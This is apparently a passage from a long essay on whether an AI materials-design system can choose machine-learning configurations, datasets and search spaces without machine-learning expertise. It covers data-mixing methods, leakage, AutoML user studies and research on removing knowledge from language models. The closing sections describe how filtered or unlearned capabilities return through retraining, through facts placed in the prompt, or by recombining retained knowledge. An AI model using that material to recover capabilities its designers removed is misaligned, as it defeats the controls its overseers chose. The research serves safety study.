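The method relies on an assumption that Liu and colleagues call rank invariance: if one blend beats another for tiny models, it should also beat it for large models trained for longer. They tested this by training 64 models with a billion parameters each on blends that were not used to fit the regression. The predicted order closely matched the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Training the 512 tiny models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one of the large models.

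RegMix's blend gave a modest gain, with a model trained on it averaging 47.3% over 14 tests, compared with 45.1% for a model trained on the blend chosen by the dataset's own curators. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes DoReMi, an earlier method, as adjusting the proportions while a proxy model trains. DoReMi reached 46.8% with ten times RegMix's compute. A model trained on the web pages alone also reached 46.8%, with no search, so a good default gave most of the gain over the curators' blend, as it did with hyperparameters.

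Liu and colleagues still had to decide which loss to minimise. They chose the loss on ordinary web pages because it tracked the test results best when they compared the 64 large models, although they had expected the loss on Wikipedia text to do so. They could have used the regression to minimise either loss just as easily. The electrolyte system is better placed to choose its target, because its own work determines that it needs accurate conductivities and for which kinds of compound.

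The selector may know more about this method than its designers would expect. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that RegMix is a version of the classical mixture experiment, in which a scientist varies the proportions of ingredients, measures the results and fits a surface to them. A system that designs compounds could hardly do without that technique, so it would already know part of the method as statistics, even if its designers had removed everything they considered machine learning.

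### What the tool's author has to settle

Someone has to set up the procedure before a selector can use it. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), who mixed data for the open language model Olmo 3, list in *Olmix* seven choices that the tool's builder must make, including the size of the small models, how many to train and what curve to fit. They found that published methods differ on most of these choices and that papers seldom justify them.

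Copying a published recipe isn't always safe either. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models with a million parameters ranked blends unreliably (a correlation of 0.73 with billion-parameter models), while those with 15 million or more did well (about 0.89). This seemed to contradict RegMix, until they found in its public code that its "1M" models were closer to 15 million parameters. Someone who followed the RegMix paper exactly would get worse rankings, even though every run would finish normally.

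Other findings of theirs are easy to store as rules. The number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of sources, and they recommend at least $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ sources, which is 54 for the 17 in RegMix. This holds for one particular curve, which predicts the score from the proportions $p$ as $c+\exp(a^\top p)$. The boosted trees that RegMix fits needed more than 118 runs in a test with 24 sources. The tool should also limit how often training repeats the same text. If $N_j$ tokens are available from source $j$, the whole run uses $R$ tokens, and no text may appear more than $k$ times, then

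$$p_j \le \frac{kN_j}{R}$$

If code makes up 5% of the available text and a training run uses as much text as the whole collection contains, a mix with 40% code repeats the code eight times. Limiting code to four repeats caps its share of the mix at 20%.

Repetition also causes a less obvious failure, in which a short test run picks the wrong blend of data. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small, high-quality source with a huge collection of web pages. If the small source has 117 million tokens and makes up half of a 10-billion-token run, the model reads it about 43 times. In a test run one-sixteenth as long, with the same blend, the model reads it fewer than three times, so the source looks more useful than it will be in the full run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text in the short run was 85 percentage points away from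 the best share in the full run. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the small source to a sixteenth of its size, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

That correction has exceptions too. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, it raised the error from 25 points to 55. They could also predict accurately without it by running tests of several lengths and extrapolating, but the most accurate version used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

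The best blend can also depend on the size of the final model. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with more factual text and less mathematics and code, which means that rank invariance can't hold exactly. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), tiny models are also poor guides when the goal includes difficult tasks like mathematics. But newer methods have improved on RegMix. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gets better results with a quarter as many small runs by using the whole course of each run and letting the blend change during training. The formula in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) produced blends with lower losses than RegMix's in all four of the paper's comparisons.

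A tool could therefore run the whole mixing procedure for a selector that understands none of it. Expertise is needed to set up the procedure and to notice when its assumptions stop holding. The selector provides the test that the final model has to pass.

### A dataset that contains the answer

Anyone who chooses by small runs, tuning or regression assumes that a better score means a better model. A dataset can make that assumption false for all of these methods at once, as an invented example shows.

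The electrolyte system is meant to sort compounds into fast and slow conductors at room temperature. Dataset A lists the composition and structure of 1,000 compounds, half of them fast. Dataset B lists the same compounds with one more column, the lowest temperature at which the laboratory took a reading. Slow conductors give a signal too weak to detect at room temperature, so the laboratory heated them and calculated their room-temperature conductivity afterwards. As a result, 95% of the fast compounds have a room-temperature reading, compared with only 5% of the slow ones.

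A model trained on dataset A classifies 80% of held-out compounds correctly. A model trained on dataset B can reach 95% without using the chemistry, by labeling a compound fast if it has a room-temperature reading, so a selector that chooses by accuracy picks B.

The system then proposes 10,000 new compounds, of which 500 are fast. Nobody has measured any of them, so the system fills in room temperature, the condition of interest.

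| | Trained on A | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| New compounds labelled fast | 2,300 | 10,000 |
| Of these, really fast | 400 (17%) | 500 (5%) |
| Accuracy on the new compounds | 80% | 5% |

The model trained on B labels everything fast and is no better than having no model. A fresh held-out set from the same table wouldn't help, because it would have the same column. A small run on B would beat a small run on A for the same reason the large one does.

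A materials scientist who knows laboratory work but no machine learning could spot the problem by asking what the column would contain for a compound that doesn't exist yet. The tool could show that question next to each column on the form and drop every column that the selector can't fill in before a compound is made.

### Leakage in published science

Knowing the field doesn't reliably prevent leakage, however. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields and found errors affecting 329 papers. Some of their counts were:

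| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 62 | 62 |
| Computer security | 30 | 30 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Genomics | 41 | 23 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 |

Eleven of the 20 reviews give both the number of papers examined and the number with errors, and together they found errors in 297 of 487 papers, or 61%. People tend to review an area when they already suspect a problem, so this figure isn't an estimate for science as a whole. The counts also include some errors other than leakage, such as an unsuitable measure of success, although leakage was found in every field. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 journal version gives a lower total of 294 papers, still in 17 fields. Their running list online had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

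Kapoor and Narayanan also looked closely at civil war prediction. Several papers had claimed that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple and decades-old method. Every one of those claims failed once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* describes one paper in which the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. If software uses the outcome to estimate missing values, the test rows end up containing information about their own outcomes. Two other papers incorrectly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in.

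These researchers knew their subject, and some presumably knew a fair amount of machine learning. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, even a reader who knew both fields couldn't have found the errors from the papers alone. They propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet, a set of questions about how they prepared and tested a model. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leak in each of the civil war papers. Whoever writes a whitelist could require a similar sheet for each dataset before approving it.

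### Who can catch which leak

Leaks differ in what it takes to find them.

| Leak | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|
| The same row is in both the training and the held-out data | A program that compares rows |
| The tool fills gaps or picks columns using all the data | A tool that always splits the data first |
| One compound appears under two names, or in two measurements | Knowledge of the subject, to say what counts as the same compound |
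| A column exists only because the outcome is already known | Knowledge of the subject |
| Somebody filled the gaps before the dataset reached the list | A record of how people made the dataset, and machine learning knowledge to see why it matters |
| A ready-trained model has already seen the held-out answers | A record of the model's training data, and machine learning knowledge |

A program can give some warning of leaks that take subject knowledge to recognize. It could train a model on each column alone and flag any column whose model is more than, say, 90% accurate. That would catch the temperature column in dataset B. But some legitimate columns also predict the answer very well, and a leak that gives only 70% accuracy looks just like a useful measurement. Somebody who knows where the column came from has to decide whether it is a leak, and the selector can often do so.

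The last two leaks in the table are harder for a selector without machine learning expertise to notice. When a dataset's missing values have been filled in, nothing marks which values are estimates, and a materials scientist has no particular reason to ask. Whoever approves the datasets therefore has to be responsible for these leaks. That person can check each dataset once, without hurry, and doesn't need to know what the selector will use it for. The exception is a column that is a leak only for some purposes. For example, the temperature column would be legitimate in a model that predicts which compounds a laboratory will have to heat.

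### Random choice in a well-made space

The tool can reach only the configurations in its search space. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from neural architecture search, which automatically searches over how many layers a neural network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. *Meta-Learning of NAS for Few-shot Learning in Medical Image Applications* (2022) divides the task into a search space, a strategy for exploring it and a way of evaluating each candidate. Early methods trained every candidate in full, which took thousands of days of processor time. Later methods shared parameters among candidates, so they didn't have to train each new design from scratch.

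For several years, researchers published increasingly elaborate search strategies, and each seemed to beat the last. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested whether the strategies were responsible for these gains by choosing designs at random while keeping the search space and parameter sharing. This gave the best result of any architecture search at the time on a standard text benchmark, and came close to the leading methods on a standard image benchmark. They also found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the published searches they examined, partly because the researchers hadn't released their random seeds. Most papers reported only the best design found, presumably from a single run, so an apparent improvement could have been due to luck rather than a better strategy.

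*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) used five image datasets to compare eight search methods with the average random design from the same space, trained in the same way. Many of the methods barely beat that average. Training details affected accuracy more than the choice of design did, and the overall layout, which people had fixed by hand, mattered more than the parts left to the search.

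The strategies could improve results only slightly because the people who built the search spaces had already excluded nearly all the bad designs. Suppose that one in a million of all possible networks is good enough, and that experts narrow the space until half of the remaining networks are good. By the measure of knowledge used earlier, the experts have supplied about 19 bits. A random selector now needs two trials on average, only one more than a perfect strategy.

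Random choice does worse in a search space that has been less thoroughly cleaned up. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, more than half of the random draws ran out of memory, and random search finished well behind the blind methods that learned from their scores. A poorer space therefore makes guided search more valuable, but it clearly makes knowledge more valuable only when trials are scarce.

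### Choosing among several spaces

If the third field of the form offers a choice of search spaces, the selector has to make the same kind of decision as the people who designed them. The tool can turn this back into a blind search by treating the name of the space as another hyperparameter, as Auto-WEKA does with the name of the algorithm.

Comparing search spaces takes extra trials, and running only a few can give the wrong answer. Suppose every configuration in a narrow space has a loss of about 0.20, while in a wide space one in ten has a loss of 0.12 and the rest have 0.40. A selector that draws five configurations from each space will miss the good ones in the wide space 59% of the time and choose the narrow space. With 30 draws, that chance falls to 4%. Comparing average losses would be worse, because the wide space has an average of about 0.37 however many draws the selector makes.

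Selectors can sometimes rule out a search space using knowledge of their own subject. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but graphite conducts electricity and diamond is an insulator. If the models in a search space take only a chemical formula as input, they must predict the same conductivity for both. A materials scientist would reject that space, provided its entry in the list states what the models take as input. This requires catalogue knowledge of the options and real knowledge of materials, but no deep expertise in machine learning.

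Knowledge of chemistry doesn't help with other choices, such as choosing between two search spaces that take the same inputs and differ only in how their networks combine information between layers. The selector then has to rely on trials, a default, or a record of which space worked on similar tasks.

The harder case is a list in which every search space leaves out the good answers. A program can catch one version of this by checking whether the best learning rate found is the highest one allowed. If it is, better values may lie beyond the limit, and the program can report that to the list's author. The selector can also compare its best model's error with the measurement error in its data. If two laboratories measuring the same compound typically differ by 20%, an average model error of 25% leaves little room for improvement, whereas an error of 80% suggests that something is missing. This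 comparison separates a hard problem from a possibly bad list, but it can't show whether the missing piece is a different kind of model or more data.

### When the list is out of date

An outdated list gives no such signal if its options still work tolerably well. A list of models for tabular data written before pretrained networks like TabPFN became available would probably have relied on boosted trees. A selector using it today would get respectable scores, with no sign that a newer model might do better without tuning. The list's author could learn this from a public comparison such as TabArena, and so could the selector if it were allowed to read it.

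Datasets go out of date too, but part of their upkeep can be automated. While building the Olmo models, Chen and colleagues repeatedly added, dropped and split sources, and rewrote their contents. Each change could alter the best blend, and recalculating it from scratch takes a new set of small runs. Their method keeps the relative proportions of the unaffected sources fixed and recalculates only the rest. For example, if a blend has three parts web pages to one part books and someone adds mathematics, the tool keeps that ratio and looks for the best share of mathematics. Over five updates ending with 64 sources, this method gave 95% of the improvement achieved by recalculating from scratch, with 74% fewer small runs.

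The shortcut works less well when the new source and the old ones help with the same tasks, because the old ratio may no longer be right. In such cases, Chen and colleagues also recalculate some of the unaffected sources, which raised the figure to 98% with 67% fewer runs. The tool can recalculate, but someone has to judge which sources overlap and whether a new source belongs on the list.

A person with deep expertise needs to approve new kinds of model, but the selector may be the first to notice that one is needed. It can describe the need in the language of its own field. For example, it can report that the compounds have up to 200 atoms in each repeating unit, that two laboratories agree to within 20%, and that the best model on the list is off by 80%. An engineer can work from that. If the selector instead asked for a particular network design, it would reveal knowledge the designers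 meant to keep out, and routinely approving such requests would let it decide what goes on the list.

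## Studies of people who use automated tools without training

People who use AutoML tools without machine learning training are the closest observed case of a selector without that expertise. Unlike the programs in the experiments described so far, they also had to define the task, including what the model should predict and how to measure its success.

### A blank form

Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, recruited 16 self-described novices, 13 of whom had little or no programming experience. Each received one of four tasks: predicting house prices (with either of two datasets), the species of an iris flower, or students' grades. Before getting any help, they had to write the description that an existing tool, Text-to-AutoML, requires from its users before an LLM writes the training code. It covers the input data, the output, the objective, the files and the evaluation metric (the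 number that measures how good the model is).

None of the 16 novices correctly identified the metric, and most of their descriptions of the data were too vague to use. For house prices, a suitable answer was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. One novice suggested "a difference of how close it is to an expected average". This is muddled, but it contains the idea of measuring how far predictions are from the truth. Someone with that idea might well have picked a reasonable metric from a list with a one-line explanation of each. The result therefore shows that novices can't fill in a blank form, which is harder than choosing from a whitelist.

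It also shows that the electrolyte system's form lacks a field for the metric. The form has fields for a configuration, a dataset and a search space, so either the tool has to set the metric or the designers have to add a fourth field.

### The same novices with an assistant

The participants then watched a five-minute video and tried again with CoAutoML, which adds a chat assistant and guided steps to Text-to-AutoML. The assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, writes a few assumptions about each column of the data for the user to correct. The user enters at least two test cases, each with inputs and the output they expect. The assistant uses these to work out what to predict, which columns to use and which metric to apply, then asks the user to confirm.

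Fifteen of the 16 participants got a model, and the median time from uploading the data was under ten minutes. A system error stopped the other participant. One of the 15 asked the tool to predict a numerical exam score instead of the letter grade the task called for, so it trained the wrong kind of model. That participant was one of the three with programming experience.

The assistant chose the metric for the novices, who had not learned to do so in those ten minutes, so it supplied the expertise they lacked. The novices told it what the columns meant and what they wanted to predict. Some did learn along the way, and one remarked, "Now I know what a model is!" To keep the selector ignorant, a designer would need an assistant that fills in the technical fields without explaining them.

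It is harder to tell whether the models were any good. The four iris models were 100% accurate, but the iris dataset is easy. The models for letter grades were right 39% of the time, which is impossible to judge without knowing how often always guessing the most common grade would be right. For one of the housing datasets, Starkova and Howley report an average error of \$1.47 million. In the standard version of that dataset, no house is worth much more than \$500,000, so either the figure is wrong or the models were useless. No experts did the same tasks with the same tool for comparison. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in doing machine learning tasks with the tool at a median of 6 out of 7.

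The test cases could have revealed a bad model, but hardly anyone entered more than the required two. A classifier that is wrong 30% of the time has a 49% chance of getting two random cases right. With ten cases, the chance falls to 3%. One participant said the metrics "didn't really mean anything" but seeing the expected and predicted outputs together made the result much clearer. More test cases might therefore have given these users a check they could understand.

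### When somebody else has set the task

Another way to help novices is to give them very few choices. Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, built a tool for training text classifiers in which the user mainly selects the input columns and the label column. The tool fixes the learning rate and most other settings. All 24 participants, including eight who had never trained a model, produced a working classifier for fake news and another for product descriptions. These classifiers were not necessarily good, but Thys and colleagues argue that people who are experimenting don't need peak performance.

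An older study, *A Neophyte With AutoML* (Bezrukavnikov and Linder, 2021), compared three automated tools with a model whose settings were chosen by professional data scientists. It tested the tools from the point of view of someone with little machine learning experience. The data came from a competition that Bezrukavnikov had entered, where the task was to predict which of four age groups a bank's customers belonged to from their spending. With 1,000 training examples, AutoGluon on its default settings was 59.7% accurate, and the professionals' model was 58.6% accurate. With 250 or 500 examples, the professionals' model beat all three tools, and it trained much faster.

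A gap of about one percentage point on a single dataset could easily be chance, but the near-beginner at least came close to the professionals. The versions of the tools in this test are now outdated. AutoGluon has had years of development since, and pretrained models for tables that often need no tuning are now available, so a beginner can probably do better today.

However, the competition had already specified what to predict and how to score the predictions, questions that the novices in the *CoAutoML* study could not answer. The four age groups were also about equal in size, which made accuracy a fair measure. The test therefore suggests that a beginner can manage without expertise in choosing configurations, but it does not show whether a beginner could have set up the task.

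### Turning a need into a task

The most detailed account of how people set up tasks for themselves is *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018). Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 people who were building models for their own purposes without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or AI, and 10 consultants whom some of these people had hired. They also surveyed another 98 non-experts.

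Most of the non-experts turned what they wanted directly into a task of the form "given X, return Y", without asking whether a model could learn Y from X. A botanist who wanted to detect plant health, for example, planned to film the plants and collect the data that biologists already use. The consultants spent up to two months on this stage. They tried simpler kinds of analysis first and looked for reasons why the task might be impossible. One consultant's rule of thumb was that if a person can't tell two categories of sentence apart, the categories are too fine. Another would ask how much money the client would save if a model predicted 20% of machine failures.

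These two months are a poor measure of how much machine learning expertise the task needed. The consultants spent part of the time learning what their clients already knew, and one interviewed several levels of management to find out how they would use the results. In the electrolyte system, the predictor's purpose is set from the start. The consultants also said that learning which models suit which data takes years, but stored records and good defaults now supply much of that knowledge.

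The two groups differed more clearly when a model performed badly. The non-experts added more data or switched to a more complex model, and none removed or simplified a feature. The consultants started with a simple model and changed one component at a time, so they would know the cause if something broke. Interpreting the result can require diagnostic knowledge, but changing one thing at a time is ordinary experimental practice, and a system that designs materials would presumably do it anyway.

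Researchers have also found more experienced users doing this work by hand. For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people who used AutoML tools at work. They averaged five years of machine learning experience, and all but two had formal training in it. The four who described turning business requirements into machine learning objectives all did so manually. Many participants also narrowed the search space before running the tool. When the tool gave one participant an overcomplicated model, they restricted the tool to one simple method and got a better result. But the same participant had also seen the tool succeed with models they would never have tried, and in that case their expertise would have got in the way.

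One of the two novices in the study gained a few percentage points in performance but took longer than before, because they spent time exploring the many unfamiliar models the tool presented. A short whitelist would have prevented the delay.

Xin and colleagues conclude that people are indispensable and that complete automation is infeasible, but the interviews show only that experienced users narrow the search and check the results because they know how to. They don't show how much worse the models would have been without those steps.

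Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 workplace users with between 2 and 16 years of machine learning experience. The main obstacles were that the tools were hard to customise, that it was hard to see how they worked, and that they raised privacy concerns. One participant said that the most difficult and valuable part of the job was turning industry knowledge, such as what counts as a reasonable level of stock in a supply chain, into the model's objective. A machine learning specialist wouldn't have that knowledge, so someone had to get it from industry experts.

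Another participant's fix required no technical knowledge. A speech service kept transcribing "7 to 9" as "729", so she asked her users to say "7 to 9 in the morning".

Users may also discover what they want only after seeing some results. Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) make this point about AutoML in general in *Position*. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but its co-authors include developers of major AutoML tools, such as Frank Hutter of Auto-WEKA. They argue that existing tools mainly optimise predictive performance, while aims such as robustness and interpretability are hard to express in advance as a single metric. A selector would therefore need to be able to revise its request after the first model comes back.

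### Choosing the measure of success

Almost all the non-experts in the study by Yang and colleagues treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and some started using a model as soon as its accuracy looked good. Accuracy can be badly misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose the electrolyte system has 10,000 candidate compounds, of which 100 (1%) are fast conductors, and needs a model to select compounds for the laboratory to test. The table compares three invented models. Precision is the share of selected compounds that are fast conductors, and recall is the share of all fast conductors that the model selects.

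| Model | Selected | Really fast | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | Undefined | 0% |
| Very cautious | 5 | 5 | 99.05% | 100% | 5% |
| Broad | 380 | 80 | 96.8% | 21% | 80% |

The broad model finds 80 of the 100 fast conductors despite having the lowest accuracy, while the model that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate and finds none. The very cautious model would score best on precision, although it misses 95 of the 100. One user interviewed by Sun and colleagues recalled a platform that reported only precision for classification.

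The best choice depends on what a discovery is worth and what a test costs. If a fast conductor is worth $v$ and testing a compound costs $c$, the broad model is better than the cautious one when

$$80v - 380c > 5v - 5c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad v > 5c$$

A laboratory that pays \$1,000 per test should therefore prefer the broad model if finding a fast conductor is worth more than \$5,000.

A person can see the problem without knowing how models learn. A materials scientist knows that fast conductors are rare and can ask how many of them the model would identify. Working out the answer takes the elementary statistics that doctors use to interpret tests for rare diseases. The values of $v$ and $c$ can come only from the scientist's own field.

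Correcting the problem inside the tool is more technical, but the tool's author can do it in advance. Many classifiers estimate the probability $p$ that a compound is fast and label it fast if $p$ is above 50%. If the probabilities are reliable and a discovery is worth $v$, the laboratory should test a compound whenever $pv$ exceeds the cost of the test, $c$, which means whenever $p > c/v$. When a discovery is worth 20 times the cost of a test, the threshold should be 5%. The form could ask for $v$ and $c$, and the tool could then set the threshold and compare models by their expected net value. The tool could also report the score from always giving the most common answer.

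Test cases would also help if the selector chose them deliberately. If 1% of compounds are fast conductors, two compounds chosen at random are both slow 98% of the time, and the model that always predicts "no" would get both right. Testing it on one well-known fast conductor would reveal the problem.

Even so, people don't always notice an imbalance when a tool displays it. Thys and colleagues gave 24 participants a diagnosis task, using a tool that showed the balance of labels and had an assistant that could explain it. Two thirds of the participants had trained models before. Seventeen of the 24 identified that the labels were unbalanced, while 18 were at least somewhat confident that they had found the problem, so at least one of them was wrong. A tool that automatically corrected for the imbalance would be safer than one that relied on the selector to notice it.

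The choice of metric also matters when a model predicts a number. The conductivities of solid electrolytes, for example, vary by many powers of ten. Suppose a model predicts 8 units for a compound whose true conductivity is 10, and 0.1 for one whose true conductivity is 0.0001. The second prediction is a thousand times too high, but its squared error is about 400 times smaller than the first one's, so it would barely affect RMSE. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale corrects this, and materials scientists routinely plot conductivity that way. A selector that knew its own field might therefore choose a better metric than a machine learning specialist who used RMSE out of habit.

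### From novices to scientific AI systems

An AI system that designs electrolytes would differ from these novices in important ways. It might know statistics and programming in addition to materials science, while most participants in the *CoAutoML* study had little programming experience and were working on assigned tasks. A teacher who really needed letter grades, for example, might not have asked for exam scores.

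Programming skill alone doesn't seem to be enough. Most of the non-experts studied by Yang and colleagues were trained software engineers, and none said that an inability to write code had held them back, but they still set infeasible goals and relied on accuracy. Knowing statistics could help more, but the study can't show whether it does because it excluded anyone with a degree in statistics. Xin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues mostly interviewed users with years of machine learning experience. So none of these studies isolates the group most relevant to the electrolyte system, which is scientists who know statistics and their own field well but have never learned machine learning.

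Interviews can identify where people get stuck, but they can't measure how much expertise would help. An experiment could measure this by giving the same form and tool to novices, scientists with statistical training, and machine learning specialists, then scoring each group's models on data that none of them had seen. If the scientists' models were as good as the specialists', the obstacles found in the interviews would mostly reflect a lack of statistical or subject knowledge. If the scientists did much worse even when the form asked about costs and the intended use, the case for a selector with machine learning expertise would be stronger.

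A selector without expertise may also be too confident to ask for help. All the non-experts Yang and colleagues interviewed said they had no doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. An overconfident person may build one bad model, but an AI system that orders hundreds of predictors could make the same mistake in every order.

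## Whether the knowledge can be kept out, and whether choosing puts it back

The novices in these studies lacked machine learning expertise. A language model in their place would have plenty, because it was trained on textbooks, code and forum posts about how to train models. Its designers would have to keep that material out of its training text, or remove what the model learned from it, and then stop the model from relearning it from the predictors it orders. The best evidence on removal comes from biology, where developers worry that a model could help someone make a weapon.

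### Filtering the training text

Unlearning, the cheaper approach, adjusts a finished model until it stops giving correct answers on some subject. This tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a little further training brought the knowledge back, even when the new text was harmless and unrelated to the subject. Filtering removes text about the subject before training, so the model never learns from it.

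In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. An LLM compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier and kept the ones it rated harmless, which lowered the share removed from that phase to 4.96%.

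A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% and guessing should give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare them. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their results in unrelated subjects did not decline.

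O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. That retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined person could go further. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, since the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than \$200,000 to make, but text about machine learning is free and plentiful.

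The filtered models did answer well, however, when the missing facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that an LLM wrote from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of a subject. It did stop models from answering well with the abstract, but no defence worked against retraining and supplied text together.

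For a whitelist, the result on prompting matters more than the result on resistance to retraining. Nobody is likely to retrain the selector on 300 million tokens about machine learning, but one page of a manual in its prompt could supply what the filter removed.

Researchers also disagree about what the retraining result means. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) takes the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrites it in different coordinates, which changes its parameters but not its outputs. The rewritten model learns more slowly than the strictly filtered one under the same kind of retraining. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, because it can come from how a network's parameters are arranged. This doesn't affect the chance-level scores, which come from tests without retraining.

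Filtering seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best filter removed individual tokens, so a useful page could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. With this filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Anthropic also reports that filtering reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise making it less capable.

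### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

A filter has to recognise the relevant text, which is difficult when fragments of it sit inside pages about something else. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model read everything, steer what it learns about one subject into a small set of parameters, and delete those afterwards. In their main experiment they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The method works as follows:

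1. Reserve a small part of each layer for biology.
2. On articles labelled as biology, work out the update for the whole network but apply it only to the reserved parameters.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Train normally on the remainder, which may contain biology that the labels missed.
4. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

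Once the reserved parameters have specialised, unlabelled biology text mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this on a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

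In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained with the new method needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered one, compared with 85 million after ordinary filtering and 13 million after a standard unlearning method. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched the 92 million, but a system that designs electrolytes can hardly work without chemistry. Even the narrow filter made the model somewhat worse at those subjects. The new method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were small and that they measured only how well the models predict text. They also expect that supplying the missing facts in the prompt would bypass their method, as it does filtering.

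Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a separate module each. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the shared network only half the time. Deleting a module leaves a model much like one trained on text with that subject filtered out. On the deleted subjects, the gap between this model and one trained on everything widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run also provides versions with and without each module. A company could in principle give its engineers the version with a machine learning module and use the version without it as the selector.

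### Why machine learning would be harder to remove

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to remove machine learning knowledge from a language model. The Lisp module is about the nearest example of removing a similar technical skill, but the shared network still learned from code in other languages. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applies unlearning to outdated programming interfaces, an even narrower target. Barez and colleagues propose but do not demonstrate using unlearning to remove what a system knows about its own development and deployment.

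*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest in subject, but it tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves. Its keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the main training data, and the resulting models did about as well as others on capability tests. But the filter looked for references to AI systems, especially negative portrayals, so an explanation of how to tune a regression could easily have passed.

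Machine learning would be hard to filter out by vocabulary, because "model", "training", "regression" and "validation" occur all over science, whereas "pathogen" is a fairly good sign that a document is about disease. Even in biology the errors are large. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

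Many materials science papers also use trained predictors and explain in the methods section how the researchers trained them. Dropping these papers would leave the electrolyte system with less knowledge of its own field. Removing only the tokens about machine learning would preserve more of that knowledge, but a model can learn a surprising amount from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model trained on English pages, picked up basic French from the phrases quoted in them.

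Suppose a filter caught everything anyway. *Removing Information Content* proves what this would achieve. If $D_H$ is the excluded sample of text and $\theta$ the trained parameters, and the rest of the training is independent of $D_H$, then

$$I(\theta; D_H) = 0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. So the parameters reveal nothing about the particular documents that the filter excluded. But the paper points out that the remaining text can still support the excluded task. For example, a model that has never read about ridge regression may know from statistics how to fit a line by least squares, know that a penalty on large values makes estimates steadier, and know how to program a minimisation. Ridge regression is those three things together.

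Barez and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on removal. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge and so have no single place in the training text. A model that has memorized no security exploits might still construct one from basic programming concepts. Similarly, the electrolyte system might reconstruct machine learning expertise from the statistics and programming its designers want it to keep.

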